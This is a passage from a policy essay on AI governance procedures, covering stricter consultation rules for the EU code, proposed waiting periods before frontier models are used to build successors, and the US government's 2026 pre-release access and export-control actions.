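An interim rule can also last too long. When Congress created OSHA in 1970, it gave the agency two years to adopt existing industry and federal standards without the usual procedure. OSHA quickly adopted exposure limits for hundreds of substances, intending to improve them later. Most of those limits still apply, because the courts struck down OSHA's attempt to update them together. Workers were better off with the old limits than with none, but adopting them quickly did not make them any easier to revise.

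### A stricter consultation procedure

The EU code's drafting rounds gave companies repeated chances to reopen settled points, and small organisations struggled to keep up. A stricter procedure would fix the number of rounds in advance and give everyone each draft at the same time, with the same notice. Officials would publish all comments and the minutes of every meeting, explain each change in writing, and reopen a settled point only if someone produced new evidence.

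These measures would require little invention. US agencies already publish comments and answer the significant ones, and the presidential order that governs White House review requires them to identify the changes they made at OIRA's suggestion. Companies can give reasonable notice too. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft allowed six weeks for public comment on a draft code of conduct for its own models. Participants in the EU process never had more than 27 days.

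Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to record who challenged each important decision and whether the challenge was accepted, overridden or ignored. They consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge more informative than the number stopped. A similar record of the code's drafting would have shown whose objections led to the removal of the check on third-party training data. Rosenbacke and colleagues would withhold challengers' names from the public to protect junior employees, but a consultation record would need to include them, because outsiders need to know whether a change came from Google or a writers' association.

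A review of fifty older mechanisms of control, from football referees to stock exchange trading halts, found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. The AI Office could likewise begin by publishing the minutes of its meetings with model providers, without waiting to redesign the whole procedure.

In 2013, the EPA introduced "stopping rules" to limit the reopening of its chemical assessments. After certain points in the process, new studies and continuing scientific disputes were no longer supposed to delay an assessment. The formaldehyde assessment still took another 11 years. The rules could not prevent the agency's own leaders from suspending the work in 2018, and consultation rules generally do little about delay caused by an agency's leaders.

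A ban on reopening points without new evidence also favours people who can pay for evidence. A chemical company can sponsor a study, but a charity with a better argument may not be able to afford one. The ban also makes bad changes as hard to reverse as good ones. A strict evidence rule might have excluded the letter in which members of the European Parliament objected to the EU code's weaker treatment of discrimination, because their objection was political. Officials would need an exception for changes that remove a protection, at least until people outside the drafting process had a chance to respond.

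### A waiting period for the developer

Companies keep developing and selling their products while officials work on most AI rules. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making companies wait instead for one use of AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that includes a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. The waiting period would initially be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

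Anthropic has adopted a shorter version itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, though it can use the model for safety and security work during that time. Amodei describes this and the company's other voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) details how an authority might check a waiting period. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact model, and the wait would begin when the auditor received it. The developer could test the model and continue training it, but each new version would need its own wait. The wait would initially be 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that appear only when many copies work together, take longer to find. In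 an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident.

The design lets training continue partly because a ban on training would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. But this also lets research continue throughout the wait, using the newest model that has completed its own wait, which may be only slightly worse than the one being tested. Lifland's estimate and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) both suggest that the total delay would therefore be modest.

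| Waiting period | Development | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 to 90 days | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90 days | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
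| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Both figures come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they are not independent, and Lifland says the uncertainty is high. Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Even so, as Gould and Bostock point out, the results fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped to gain from pacing. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one.

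The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start the clock only when the company releases the model to the public. He reasons, according to *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), that a company that isn't confident enough to let customers use a model shouldn't use it for something riskier. Public release would expose the model to far more testing than a few auditors could do. But the rule would give companies a reason to release a model before its safeguards are ready, because each week they delayed the release would postpone their research. Anthropic, for example, has paused general releases of new frontier models while it improves its safeguards against misuse.

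### Who controls the clock

Some critics think the leading companies would benefit from these rules. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". In September, Karpf had objected to letting the industry police itself in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. Amodei had already acknowledged such accusations in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

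The waiting period is weak evidence of capture. It would apply to companies at or near the frontier, so it would restrict Anthropic more than a small competitor. But it would also make it harder for a rival to overtake Anthropic by automating its research faster. The leading companies would probably also have the most influence over what counts as "significantly greater capabilities", since they hold most of the data. Amodei wants states to be free to set stricter rules in most areas, according to a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Stalling a federal rule would then be less useful to companies, because they would still face state laws.

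Officials who can extend the wait may have reasons to do so. The public may blame an official who clears a dangerous model, but few people will notice one who asks for another month. Officials may also use the delay to get something in return. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, warns that if the White House vets models before release, it can extract concessions from companies that cannot earn revenue until it agrees. A request for safety data could become a demand about what a model may say.

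Lawmakers could set a maximum length for proceedings, require written reasons for each extension and let the company go to court. But if the time limit keeps running no matter who causes the delay, the company can gain by withholding information until the last day. A better rule would pause the time limit while the company owes the authority a document, and let it run when the authority is late.

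### Government access before release

The United States already has a voluntary waiting period of another kind. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release (Al Habtoor Research Centre). The order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Just Security, a legal website, explained that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from Congress. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued on the same site, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, that the order built the structure for workable regulation but failed to make it mandatory.

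On 10 June, Amodei also called for a stronger measure, compulsory testing, and complained that legislation moves very slowly, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Two days later, the Commerce Department acted quickly and applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably exclude every foreign user. They returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

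OpenAI was also affected. On 26 June, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, reports that OpenAI did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the action against Anthropic served as an implicit threat, so other companies could hardly treat the framework as voluntary.

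The government first intervened ten days after the order, far faster than any rulemaking described so far. It could act so quickly because it used existing powers that require no public consultation. But outsiders could not see which standard the models had failed or what had changed by 1 July. The newsletter Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result arbitrary licensing after the fact. One of the newsletter's contributors suspected that the administration was less worried about the model than angry with Anthropic after a dispute over military uses of Claude. The Center for American Progress distrusts the administration but accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

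The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, so its details are also secret. Adam Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. Without access to the rules, neither developers nor people who want a thorough review can tell whether a 30-day review is running late.

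The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Some evidence would have to stay secret, since describing a model's hacking abilities in detail could help attackers. But the government could still publish the start date, the legal basis, the general reason and the date when the restriction ends unless officials renew it. The Commerce Department could have met all of those conditions in June without delaying its action.
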